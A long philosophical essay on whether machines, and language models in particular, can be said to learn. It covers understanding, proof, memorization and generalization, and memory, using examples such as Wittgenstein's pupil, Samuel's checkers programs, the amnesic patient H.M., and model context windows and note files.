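This process fits Antony's description of an intelligible cause, since the procedure responds to the features of the text that carry the information. It also comes close to the mechanism Margolis and Laurence require, one whose function is to extract information from its surroundings. Copying a file onto a second computer is more like taking the company's Italian pill. The result depends reliably on Icelandic, because someone trained the original on it, but no Icelandic sentence affected the machine that received the file.

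Fodor's argument is also no stronger against machines than against people. Rule and Piantadosi explain that the layout of a neural network fixes in advance every setting its weights could take, so training only selects among those settings. If that means the network learns nothing new, the same argument implies that a child doesn't either.

Training differs from reading in other ways. A person who reads that Oslo is the capital of Iceland may notice the mistake and ignore it. In the basic training procedure, a false sentence shifts the scores towards the falsehood, and only other text shifts them back. A reader also normally has a lived experience of reading, such as interest or boredom. Whether a network has any lived experience during training is a separate question, and the calculation would be the same either way. Engineers who write that a model learned from experience are using "experience"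 in its evidential sense.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, computer scientists known for work on programs that learn from rewards, use "experience" more narrowly. In their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), it means data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what follows, as opposed to data produced by people. They argue that relying on human data limits what AI can learn, because it contains only what people already know. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated some 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs. They expect future agents to learn continuously from such interaction over months or years, instead of in short, separate conversations.

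Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. Someone who judges a cake recipe by reading it is predicting how the cake will turn out, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was good. An agent rewarded only according to the reader's predictions can't discover a recipe that the reader underrates. This is a sound argument about evidence as far as it goes, but a poorly chosen measure of success can mislead an agent just as a poor judge can. The idea is also older than the essay suggests. MENACE's beads changed only as a result of games it had played, and Samuel's program learned partly by playing against itself.

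The essay's argument neither requires nor supports the claim that such agents would have experiences as Mary does when she leaves her room, though its title might suggest this. In the cake example, the person tastes the cake and the agent receives a report. A robot with a camera could go further and learn by trial and error to sort red apples from green ones, and we could correctly say that it had learned to tell red from green. Saying that it had learned what red looks like would be a much stronger claim, because that is true only if red looks some way to the robot.

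## Whether learning requires comprehension

The robot that learned to tell red apples from green ones may not know that apples are fruit, or that anyone wants them sorted. It would then lack two kinds of understanding, one of the content (what it is sorting) and one of the situation (that a lesson or some practice is under way).

A person can be aware that there is something to learn without grasping it, or the reverse. A student who sits through a physics lecture in a language she doesn't speak knows that someone is teaching her but follows none of it. A toddler who starts to say "goed" instead of "went" has picked up the rule for the English past tense without knowing that there was a rule to learn.

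Whether learning requires understanding the content depends on the grammatical construction. "Ana learned how the pump works, but she doesn't understand how it works" is a contradiction. "Ana learned to use the pump, but she doesn't understand how it works" can be true, as it is for most people who use pumps. "Learn that" requires some understanding, but it can be partial. Ben can learn from his bank that his bond has a negative yield while having only a hazy idea of what a yield is. If he understood none of the words, though, he would have learned only the sentence, not the fact about his bond.

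A grasp of the situation seems less necessary for learning, since "The toddler learned the rule, but she had no idea she was learning anything" makes sense. But the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn thought that even the most basic human learning requires some understanding of what is going on.

### Hamlyn on conditioning and rote learning

Hamlyn held that learning always means gaining new knowledge and understanding. Yayeh (2017), in a review with the same title as Hamlyn's book *Experience and the Growth of Understanding*, explains that for Hamlyn a learner connects new knowledge with what they already know. Conditioning doesn't in itself produce knowledge, so Hamlyn concluded that it isn't learning.

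Kodelja bases this conclusion on the premises that learning must at least involve acquiring knowledge through experience, and that a change in behaviour is due to learning only if it results from that knowledge. The volunteers who came to blink at a tone without realizing that it predicted a puff of air don't meet this standard, because their blinking didn't result from anything they knew. A volunteer who noticed the pattern and braced for the puff would meet it.

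Yayeh objects that Hamlyn's position conflicts with the existing body of knowledge, in which conditioning has a recognized place. This shows how psychologists use the word "learning", and Hamlyn could reply that they use it too loosely. Kodelja quotes a remark by Hamlyn himself that raises a stronger objection: "many abilities acquired by animals through learning involve little or no understanding". If this is true, learning as such can't require understanding.

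Kodelja suggests that Hamlyn's claim about conditioning applies only to people. If so, "learn" would mean one thing for people and another for animals, and a sentence that used it once for both should sound like a pun, as "She took her hat and her time" does. But "The dog and the toddler both learned to come at the whistle" sounds ordinary. Hamlyn's standard fits "learn that" much better, since it would be wrong to say that the blinking volunteers had learned *that* a puff follows the tone.

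Hamlyn's claim about rote learning is more modest. He wrote that even here "it is essential to understand what is going on", and that understanding matters much more in higher forms of learning. Hermann Ebbinghaus's classic experiments on memory fit this claim. In the 1880s the German psychologist memorized lists of meaningless syllables, such as GOC, TER and BIV, and tested how much he could recall later. He understood what he was doing and why, even though the lists had no content to understand.

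### A poem in an unknown language

Suppose a singer who speaks no Finnish learns a Finnish poem by heart from a recording. We can naturally say, "She learned the poem, but she doesn't understand a word of it," so learning by heart doesn't require understanding the content. But because she doesn't understand the poem, she can't use its meaning to work out a word she has forgotten, and she won't notice if the recording skips a verse.

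Hamlyn could accept all this. The singer knows that the sounds are words, that they form a poem and that she has to reproduce them in order, and Hamlyn thought learning requires this kind of understanding.

A test of his claim needs an example in which the learner lacks that understanding too. Suppose a two-year-old's grandfather says a Latin grace before dinner every night, and one evening the child says it before he does, more or less correctly. She doesn't know that Latin is a language or that the grace is a prayer, nobody has tried to teach her, and she hasn't been practising. Her family would still say that she has learned the grace. People also readily say that a parrot has learned the first line of a song, although the parrot presumably doesn't know that songs have lines.

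A defender of Hamlyn might answer that the child must at least recognize the sounds as the ones she heard yesterday and have some sense of where the grace begins and ends. That is probably true, but if "understanding what is going on" requires only this, a computer program that recognizes a stored chess position understands as much. So Hamlyn's claim is either false of the child or too weak to exclude machines. It is still a good description of deliberate memorizing, which is what people have in mind when they define learning as memorizing, as many of those whom Säljö and others questioned did.

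### Wittgenstein's pupil

The child who memorized the grace can only repeat it, whereas someone learning a rule has to apply it to cases no one has shown them. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what shows that a learner can do this, using the example of a pupil learning to write out series of numbers.

In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher writes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and asks a pupil to copy it. If the pupil writes the digits in no order, the lesson has failed. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, he is making a systematic mistake, and Wittgenstein says we are tempted to say he has understood wrongly. A pupil might also make occasional slips, which differ from disorder only in their frequency. Wittgenstein declines to say how many numbers the pupil must get right before we can say he has mastered the series.

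Later the teacher tells the pupil to keep adding 2, and checks his work up to 1,000. Past that point the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He seems to have taken the instruction as others would take "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on". Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both rules.

Wittgenstein argues that what goes through a pupil's mind does not settle which rule he has learned. He describes someone who watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that the series was easy. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding itself, since a formula could come to mind in someone who had no idea how to use it. The surrounding circumstances,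 such as the person's training in algebra and success with earlier series, justify the claim to understand.

The philosopher Saul Kripke took the example further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he presented a sceptical argument that no fact about a person's behaviour or mind determines which rule that person has been following. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that Kripke had misread Wittgenstein, who held that people show their grasp of a rule in what they call obeying it and going against it. On either reading, a finite run of right answers doesn't prove that a learner has grasped the intended rule. This is as true of people as of machines, so it can't be a reason to doubt only machines.

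The pupil had also learned something before he reached 1,000. We can accurately say that he learned to count in twos up to 1,000 but never grasped the rule, which is the same distinction as in the example of the pump. He had learned *to* do something within a certain range, but not *what* the teacher meant by "add 2".

### Three conditions for learning a function

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, in *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (2018), made proof central to what they call "real learning", and concluded that machine-learning machines do not learn. They discuss functions that assign a natural number to every natural number, arguing that every mathematical model of learning relevant to the question ultimately concerns such functions. An agent has really learned a function only if it meets three conditions:

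1. It understands the function's formal definition.
2. It can produce the function's value for every natural number.
3. It can prove that these values are correct.

"Can" here ignores limits of time, space and energy, since nobody could calculate every value. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that "understands" is a notoriously difficult word, and replace the first condition with a test. The agent must correctly answer questions about the definition and support each answer with a correct proof that it has itself discovered and expressed. They say that mathematicians since Euclid have shown their understanding in this way.

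Their example is the factorial function, written n!, which multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 to n. So 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, and by convention 0! is 1. A student comes home and says that she learned it today, and a parent tests her by asking whether the factorial of every number greater than 1 is even. She says yes, because the product always includes 2.

The parent then asks whether n! is always greater than n + (n + 1), and if not, whether it is from some point on. The claim fails at n = 3, since 6 is less than 7, but holds at n = 4, since 24 is greater than 9. To show that it continues to hold, the student assumes that n! is greater than 2n + 1 for some n of at least 4. The next factorial is n + 1 times as large, so it is more than 5 × (2n + 1), or 10n + 5, which is greater than the required 2n + 3. Each case therefore implies the next, so the claim holds for every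 whole number from 4 upwards. For the third condition, the student has to justify particular values, for example by deriving 5! = 120 from the definition.

The argument against machines considers two kinds of function. No computer can compute the first kind, so no computer can learn it. An example is the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest row of 1s that a simple computing machine of a given size can print before stopping. Bringsjord and colleagues believe that people can learn some of these functions, though this is contested. Computers can compute the second kind, which includes the factorial. A neural network can train on pairs such as "4, 24" (labelled right) and "4, 25" (labelled wrong) until it gives the correct value for all but finitely many numbers. But according to Bringsjord and colleagues, the machine-learning models of the time couldn't reproduce an accurate definition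 of the function, let alone prove anything from it.

The argument depends mainly on that last premise, which is an observation about technology. In the formal version, the corresponding step is that the conditions for machine learning contain no proofs, and the justification given is "inspection".

### Does ordinary learning need proof?

Bringsjord and colleagues expected the complaint that their definition is unnaturally demanding, and answered that textbooks have asked students for proofs for centuries and that newcomers have no right to overturn a meaning established over millennia. Their principle is reasonable, but it counts against their third condition. Parents have long said that a seven-year-old has learned to add, and shopkeepers learned multiplication without proving any of it. "He learned his times tables, but he couldn't prove that a single entry was right" makes sense. Proof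 is part of learning mathematics as mathematicians practise it, but only a small part of what people call learning arithmetic.

Another objection was that toads can learn, even though they can't learn a function in this sense. Bringsjord and colleagues agreed that toads can't learn a function, and replied that the mathematical definitions of machine learning are absurd precisely because a toad could meet them. This reply addresses whether toads learn the factorial function, but it gives no reason to deny that they learn other things, so it can't support the general claim that anything that fails the three conditions doesn't learn.

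Kodelja replies that "real learning" has two senses. It can mean learning that isn't merely apparent, or the highest human kind, in which the learner understands the material and gains justified true belief. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the second, so machines that fall short of it may still be learning at a lower level. This seems right, although Bringsjord and colleagues' closing recommendation seems to go beyond the highest kind. They wanted engineers to warn the public that machine learning isn't real learning, because the public associates learning with schoolchildren and students.

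The more recent *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) defines learning without requiring any understanding. Under its definition, a machine learns a function when it succeeds in computing it. The machine succeeds only if each value has a proper derivation in a formal system to which the record of the data has been added. The derivation serves some of the purposes that proof serves for Bringsjord and colleagues, but the machine doesn't have to understand it. Similarly, when an accountant follows a correct procedure, every total has a justification, whether or not the accountant could give it.

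Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, also separate learning from comprehension. They adopt Mitchell's definition of learning and argue that a system can extract a procedure from data and use it to solve a problem without understanding what the data or the task means. Since every such system carries out a sequence of computational steps, they see no need to mention understanding when explaining what it does. If this showed that machines lack understanding, it could equally show that people do, because a complete account of a person's nerve cells might not mention understanding either. But it does show that we can call a system a learner without having to say that it understands.

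### Samuel's two checkers programs

Samuel built two kinds of learning into his checkers programs, and the difference in how they performed clearly shows the contrast between memorizing and generalizing.

One of Samuel's programs learned by rote. It stored the board positions it met in play, each with a score calculated by looking several moves ahead. When a later search ended at a stored position, the program used the old score, which already reflected an earlier search. If each search looked three moves ahead, the program could in effect look six moves ahead. The other program learned by generalization. It rated positions by adding up weighted features of the board and kept revising the weights as it played. It started with the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The list didn't specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good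 or bad. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of playing time was enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who programmed it.

According to Samuel, whom Kodelja quotes, the rote program soon imitated master play in the opening and learned to avoid most of the obvious traps in the endgame, but it always played the middle game poorly. The generalizing program never learned to play conventionally and its openings were often weak, but it soon played a good middle game. Both programs could usually win once they were a piece ahead.

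The structure of the game probably explains most of this. Every game starts from the same position, so early positions recur and a stored score is useful. By the middle game there are so many possible positions that the one on the board has rarely come up before, but a weighted sum can rate any position. The generalizing program could therefore extend what it had learned to new cases, which is one of the usual tests of comprehension. However, it could not explain its moves, and what it had learned about the middle game was a list of numbers.

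People would say that both programs learned to play checkers, and they might add that the rote program had learned its openings by heart. Kodelja argues that if even Samuel's rote program learned in the way that people learn by rote, then more advanced programs certainly learn. That follows only if rote learning counts as learning, but the examples of the singer and the child with the grace suggest that most people think it does.

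### Memorizing and generalizing in language models

Language models do both, and a correct answer alone doesn't show which they have done. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginning of a passage from their training text and checked whether they continued it word for word. Models did this more often when they were larger, when the passage had appeared more times in training, and when the researchers gave them a longer beginning. One model, GPT-J, had memorized at least 1 per cent of its training text. So a model reciting a famous speech is no better evidence of comprehension than the singer reciting the Finnish poem.

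A simpler experiment shows a network moving from memorizing to generalizing. Alethea Power and colleagues, in *Grokking* (2022), trained small networks on tables of clock arithmetic. On a clock with 97 hours, for example, 50 + 60 is 13, because counting starts again after 97. One network saw half the entries in a division table. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but hardly any of the hidden entries right until about 100,000 steps. By around a million steps, it got nearly all of the hidden entries right too.

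Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then worked out what such a network had learned when it was trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number as angles around circles and combined the angles with rules from trigonometry, much as one might add hours by turning a clock hand. This explains why it gave correct answers to sums that were not in its training data. Wittgenstein's teacher had less evidence, because the teacher could see only what the pupil wrote. However, these were small networks trained on a single table. The same kind of network can learn from text, but nobody has a comparably complete account of how a large language model answers most questions.

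Problems that no one has solved provide a different kind of evidence, because there is no solution in the training text to memorize.

### Computer-checked proofs and the 2018 argument

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released several AI-produced results of this kind. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that they settled two problems, including the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that he had posed in 2010 and 2015 for large online collaborations of mathematicians.

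The conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, the shortest route along the edges between opposite corners takes three steps. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that such a route never takes more steps than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found an exception in 2010. Mathematicians then asked whether the number of steps could at least stay below some polynomial, a formula such as n²d, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists.

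The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result at once because it has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. "I have not looked at the proof," Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts adds that the smallest shape in the construction reportedly has a number of dimensions that would take about ten billion billion digits to write out, so nobody could have found it by trying examples.

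It would be natural to say that Huiberts learned that week that the conjecture is false. Huiberts understood what the conjecture says and worked out what its failure means for a common method of optimization, without having seen why it fails. Learning *that* something is so doesn't require understanding the reason for it, even in mathematics. Lean can check a proof, though few people would say that it understands polytopes, and the certificate shows that a proof can be correct and checked before any of its recipients has understood it.

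The result also undermines Bringsjord and colleagues' premise. In 2018 they could say that proofs were absent from machine learning, and that no machine in the remotely foreseeable future would have the attributes that real learning requires. Disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is far harder than the exercises about factorials, and ordinary language models now answer those exercises with definitions and proofs. AI systems therefore meet the third condition for functions like the factorial, and they meet the first condition in its test form.

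That test requires the agent to discover its proofs itself. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the work. This affects how much credit the model deserves for that proof, but it matters much less for the factorial, where anyone can ask a model a new question and watch it answer without help.

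The second condition, giving the value for every number, is harder to assess. A model that writes out the rule for factorials and follows it step by step can in principle continue for ever, as a person with endless paper could, but both will eventually make a mistake. The condition ignores limits of time and space, but it is unclear whether it also ignores carelessness.

One remaining question is whether passing the test amounts to understanding. Bringsjord has defended John Searle's argument that computers can't understand anything, but the 2018 paper deliberately did not rely on it. Anyone who now says that the machine proves everything but understands nothing has to return to the original first condition and argue for it in another way. A second question is how a system comes to meet the conditions. The formal version of the 2018 argument concerns a machine that fits examples of a function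 and *thereby* really learns it. Fitting pairs such as "4, 24" still doesn't guarantee that a network can prove anything. That part of the argument survives, but only as a criticism of a definition of learning. It no longer shows that machines built by machine learning can't really learn.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

Bringsjord and colleagues also noted that vision systems, in tests designed to fool them, had classified a turtle as a gun with 99 per cent confidence. A student who had really learned the factorial function, they wrote, would never answer "24" when asked for the factorial of a turtle. They took such errors as a sign that the systems did not understand turtles or guns.

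Current models make far fewer errors of this sort, but they still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations on its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

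On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent. Probability alone accounts for part of such a drop, since someone with a 97 per cent chance of getting each of four separate questions right will get all four right only about 89 per cent of the time.

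The scores also exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, which is a sensible way to measure reliability. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a human reader.

These failures are doubtful evidence about comprehension. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were in visual perception, where more time to reason helped models much less than it did with text. A person with poor eyesight who misreads a neon sign can still understand the question. The best models also succeeded at nearly every task at least once in several attempts, so they seldom lacked the ability entirely.

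People who have really learned something also make mistakes about it. Bringsjord and colleagues themselves give "Show that the factorial of every number is even" as a challenge for a future AI, although the factorials of 0 and 1 are both 1. Nobody would conclude that they haven't learned the factorial function, since they state the claim correctly elsewhere and could obviously fix the mistake.

The pattern of errors matters more than their number, as it did with Wittgenstein's pupil. A model that miscounts mugs now and then has learned to count them, though not reliably. But if it miscounts them whenever two overlap, it has probably learned something else that gives the right answer only when the mugs don't overlap.

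## Whether learning requires memory

The singer who learned a Finnish poem by heart may have forgotten most of it a year later. People would still say that she had learned it, but not if she had forgotten each line before the next one began.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), "memory" in its broadest sense covers all the varied outcomes of learning, including any change that experience makes to how someone tends to behave. In this sense, learning involves memory by definition. Whether learning requires memory in any of three narrower senses is an open question. *Retention* means that the change lasts. *Recall* means that the learner can bring back the content, for instance by reciting a poem. *Recollection* means that the learner remembers acquiring it, for instance the evenings spent with a recording of the poem.

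Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction between habit memory (still being able to ride a bicycle), propositional memory (remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary) and recollective memory (remembering a visit to Budapest).

### Learned and forgotten

"She learned the poem and then forgot it" makes sense, so a person can have learned something she no longer remembers. Learning does seem to require some retention, because "She learned the poem, but at no point did she know it" is a contradiction.

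The tense of the verb matters too. "Ana learned the Greek alphabet at school, but she doesn't know it now" is an ordinary remark, whereas "Ana has learned the Greek alphabet, but she doesn't know it" is puzzling. The English perfect normally reports a result that still holds. Even so, "has learned" may only suggest, not guarantee, that the learner still has the ability. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that anyone we describe as able to swim "has learned to swim and has not forgotten". Ryle would not have needed to add "and has not forgotten" if "has learned" guaranteed it.

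Learning a skill doesn't require recall. Many sailors have learned to tie a bowline but can't describe how. Learning a fact is compatible with a temporary failure of recall, so Ben can have learned his neighbour's name even if he can't think of it at the moment. But if he could never have produced the name, we would want some other sign that he had learned it, such as recognizing it on a letterbox. Stanley and Krakauer argue that knowing a fact doesn't require being able to put it into words, and they borrow Wittgenstein's example that people know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say. But if a fact could make no difference to what Ben says or does, there would be no reason to think he had learned it.

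Learning can do without recollection more easily than it can do without the other two. Many people know that Lincoln was president during the American Civil War but don't remember where they learned it, an example that Stanley and Krakauer take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Hardly anyone remembers learning the words of their first language.

### H.M. and the mirror

People who can't say when they learned about Lincoln have usually forgotten a lesson from long ago. But one patient still improved even though he forgot his lessons within minutes.

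In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville tried to control the severe epilepsy of a 27-year-old American, known as H.M., by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation made the seizures much rarer, but H.M. could no longer remember what he had eaten for breakfast or find his way around the hospital. His speech, his intelligence and most of his earlier memories were intact.

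The psychologist Brenda Milner first tested H.M. in 1955. In a memoir published by the Society for Neuroscience, she describes taking him two learning tasks on a later visit. One was a maze with 28 choice points, which he had to follow with a stylus. He never mastered it, because by the time he reached the end he had forgotten the beginning.

The other task was mirror drawing. H.M. had to trace a five-pointed star, keeping between its two outlines, while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. People tend to move their hand the wrong way at the points of the star. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* attributes the difficulty to conflicting responses they have already learned too well. H.M. did 30 trials over three days, and his results followed a typical learning curve. At the end of the last trial, he had no idea he had done the task before.

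Milner reported no results from healthy volunteers for comparison, but later researchers did. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) tested patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease on successive days. The patients recalled and recognized little of the practice, yet they acquired and kept the skill as well as the control group did, and could transfer it to a different pattern. H.M. was one of the patients. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, gives his schedule as seven trials on each of three successive days, then seven more after a week, after 15 days and after nearly a year. He still had the skill at the last session.

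Like H.M., other patients with severe memory loss have learned new motor skills. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues gave 28 such patients a rotor pursuit task, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target, and all 28 learned it normally.

### What the case proves

H.M. retained a skill for months without recollecting any of the practice through which he acquired it. Milner describes this as "learning without any sense of familiarity", and the phrase is not a contradiction. So learning doesn't require recollection, even of events from an hour earlier.

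H.M.'s case doesn't show that learning can occur without retention. His improvement at tracing the star carried over from one day to the next, which is the evidence that he learned to do it. He is said not to have learned the maze because nothing carried over.

Many neuroscientists have also concluded that skills don't depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer object that someone explained the task to H.M. afresh each time. He needed those facts to start, and only forgot afterwards that he had used them. A tennis player who had to be told before every match what a racket is for would not count as skilled. They think H.M. gained only motor acuity, meaning more precise and smoother movement, which is one component of a skill. This is a good argument about the word "skill", but it doesn't show that the word "learn" is wrong for H.M., since Stanley and Krakauer themselves say that such patients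 learn this component over days of practice.

How H.M. managed the task is also less clear than textbooks suggest. When people adapt to a distorted view of their hand, part of the correction is automatic and part is deliberate. According to *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, the automatic part works against them in mirror tasks, even after a few days of practice. So it is puzzling that someone could master mirror drawing without deliberate strategies. H.M. may have worked out a strategy anew in each session, or practice may have produced some other automatic change.

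His amnesia was not total either. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, report that he could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after the operation. He recognized President Kennedy on a half-dollar coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, but could say nothing more about the event. He also began the mirror-drawing task with 27 years of ordinary memories, including how to hold a pencil and what a star is. His case therefore can't show how much a person could learn without ever having been able to recollect anything.

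### How long a change must last

Psychology textbooks commonly define learning as a "relatively permanent" change in behaviour, or in the capacity for it, that results from experience. The psychologist Gregory Kimble used the phrase as early as 1961. The qualification excludes temporary changes that nobody would call learning. A runner slows down after nine laps, and a cinemagoer's eyes adjust to the dark, but rest and daylight reverse these changes.

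The phrase sets no minimum duration, and researchers apply it loosely. They count habituation as learning even though they expect it to wear off once the stimulus stops. In the slime moulds habituated to quinine, it wore off within two days.

In everyday speech, learning a piece of news requires even less memory. Suppose Ben hears that a party is off, and a minute later a knock on the head makes him forget the conversation. We can still say that he learned the party was off and then forgot it. H.M. was in a similar position in 1966, when Milner and colleagues took him to Boston while his mother was in hospital. They explained the situation repeatedly on the journey, but he could never give a clear account of it, and by the next day he seemed unaware that anyone in his family had been ill. It would make sense to say that he learned of his mother's illness several times on the day of the journey.

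Milner found that H.M. could hold on to the number 584 for at least 15 minutes by constantly combining and recombining the digits, but he forgot the whole episode as soon as a new topic distracted him. It would be odd to say that he had learned the number by heart, because he was keeping it in mind. He did so for much longer than Ben knew about the party, so the length of time can't explain the difference between the two cases.

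The grammatical construction used with "learn" better explains when learning requires lasting memory. To learn *that* something is so is to come to know or accept it. This can happen in an instant, and the learner has to retain the fact only long enough to take it in. To learn something by heart, or to learn *to* do something, is to gain an ability that lasts after the learner has turned to other things. H.M. could keep 584 in mind only until the subject changed, so he had not learned it by heart.

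The ability doesn't actually have to last, as long as it would have lasted if nothing unusual had happened. A woman who learns to juggle in the afternoon and has a stroke that evening still learned to juggle. The requirement that learning be "relatively permanent" therefore suits abilities fairly well but is too strict for learning a piece of news. These judgments are based on invented sentences, not on surveys of what people say.

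### What training leaves behind

A language model can take in a fact during training, from its current input, or from a file of notes, and what lasts afterward differs among the three.

Suppose that 40 articles in a model's training text report that the bridge at Velmar, an invented town, closed in 2024. Training on each article slightly changes the model's billions of weights. The model keeps no separate copy of the article, so these changes are its only trace. After enough of these changes, the model completes "The bridge at Velmar closed in" with "2024". Engineers save the weights to disk, and the change lasts as long as the file exists and no later training undoes it.

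The model then has retention and recall but not recollection, like someone who knows about Lincoln but can't remember the lesson. Its weights contain no dated record of when training reached an article, so if a user asks where it learned about the bridge, it can only produce a likely answer and may name a newspaper that never covered the story. Models memorize some passages word for word, so one might correctly reproduce an article's headline and date, but that would still be recall of the article's content.

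### What lasts in a conversation

In-context learning does not change a model's weights. Suppose a user explains that in a private code *cat* becomes *dbu*, *dog* becomes *eph* and *sun* becomes *tvo*, and asks for the code for *pen*. The software splits this message into short pieces called tokens and feeds them to the model. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, using the numbers for the tokens before it. The numbers at the end of the message therefore come to reflect the pattern in the examples, in which each letter moves one place along the alphabet. The last layer turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer *qfo* is complete.

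This leaves the weights unchanged. Only the text of the conversation lasts, and the software supplies it again with each new message. The amount of text that a model can take in at once is its context window. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even windows of a million tokens or more are finite, and that models use information unevenly depending on its position in the window. If a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to drop or summarize the earlier part, and a summary may keep a decision but lose the reason for it. A new conversation begins without the three examples, so the model can no longer read the code.

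The model has the code only while it is in the conversation, much as H.M. had 584 only while he kept it in mind. But the code survives a change of subject, which 584 did not. The user can talk to the model about gardening for an hour, then ask for another word in code, and the model will still get it right. People would probably say that the model learned the code and lost it when the conversation ended.

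While the conversation lasts, the model can also report where the rule came from, because the user's first message is still part of its input. Training, by contrast, makes a lasting change but leaves no record of its source. Even within the conversation, "recollection" may be too strong a word, because consulting a transcript is more like reading a diary than remembering.

### Notes in a file

Many chatbots and other AI systems can also save notes. A typical sequence goes like this:

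1. A user mentions that her sister is called Petra.
2. The model, whose instructions tell it to note lasting facts about the user, outputs a command to save "Sister's name: Petra".
3. An ordinary program carries out the command and writes the line to a file.
4. A month later, the user starts a new conversation and asks for ideas for her sister's birthday.
5. The program searches the file, finds the line and inserts it into the model's input.
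6. The model mentions Petra in its answer, just as if the user had supplied the name a moment earlier.

The note lasts until someone deletes it, so if the company replaces the model, the new one can read the old notes. Finding the right note is the weak point. Hou and colleagues explain that as notes pile up, stale and poor ones crowd out the useful ones. A system called MemoryBank deals with this by strengthening important information and letting the rest fade, modeled on the human forgetting curve that Ebbinghaus drew from his nonsense syllables.

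It is debatable whether someone who relies on notes has learned what they contain. If H.M. had carried a card that read "Mother is in hospital" and looked at it every hour, we might say that the card kept reminding him, not that he had learned where she was. "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, suggests the opposite view. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. If so, he presumably learned the address when he wrote it down.

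The chatbot is easier to describe, because we can name the larger system without deciding where anyone's mind ends. "The assistant has learned my sister's name" is true of the model, the program and the file together. The model alone has not learned it, because its weights have not changed and other users of the same model will get no answer about Petra.

Hou and colleagues are stricter about abilities. Programmers often write files of rules for their coding assistants and revise the rules as a project goes on, which improves the assistants' performance. Hou and colleagues accept that this serves part of the function of learning, but they don't count it as the system's own learning because a person made the revisions. They do count systems like Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager uses a language model to write short pieces of code for tasks in the game, saves them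 in a library and reuses them. Its library is a better candidate for something learned than the note about Petra, because it lets the system do more.

### Updating models after release

In continual learning, a system keeps acquiring knowledge or abilities without losing old ones. For a released model, this has traditionally meant updating its weights further.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. That claim is too sweeping if "learn" has its ordinary meaning, since a model can pick up a code from three examples. It is much closer to the truth about the model's weights. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research up to early 2026, still treats the move from one-off training to continual updating as the field's central problem.

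The amnesic patient H.M. got better at a tracing task over three days of practice, even though he remembered none of it. People sometimes compare released chatbots to patients with amnesia, but a model with fixed weights and no notes can solve the same kind of puzzle in a thousand separate conversations without getting any better at it.

Companies do, however, revise released models in successive versions, as Hou and colleagues note, and the interval between versions can be short. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described using records of which suggestions users had accepted to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor took about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one.

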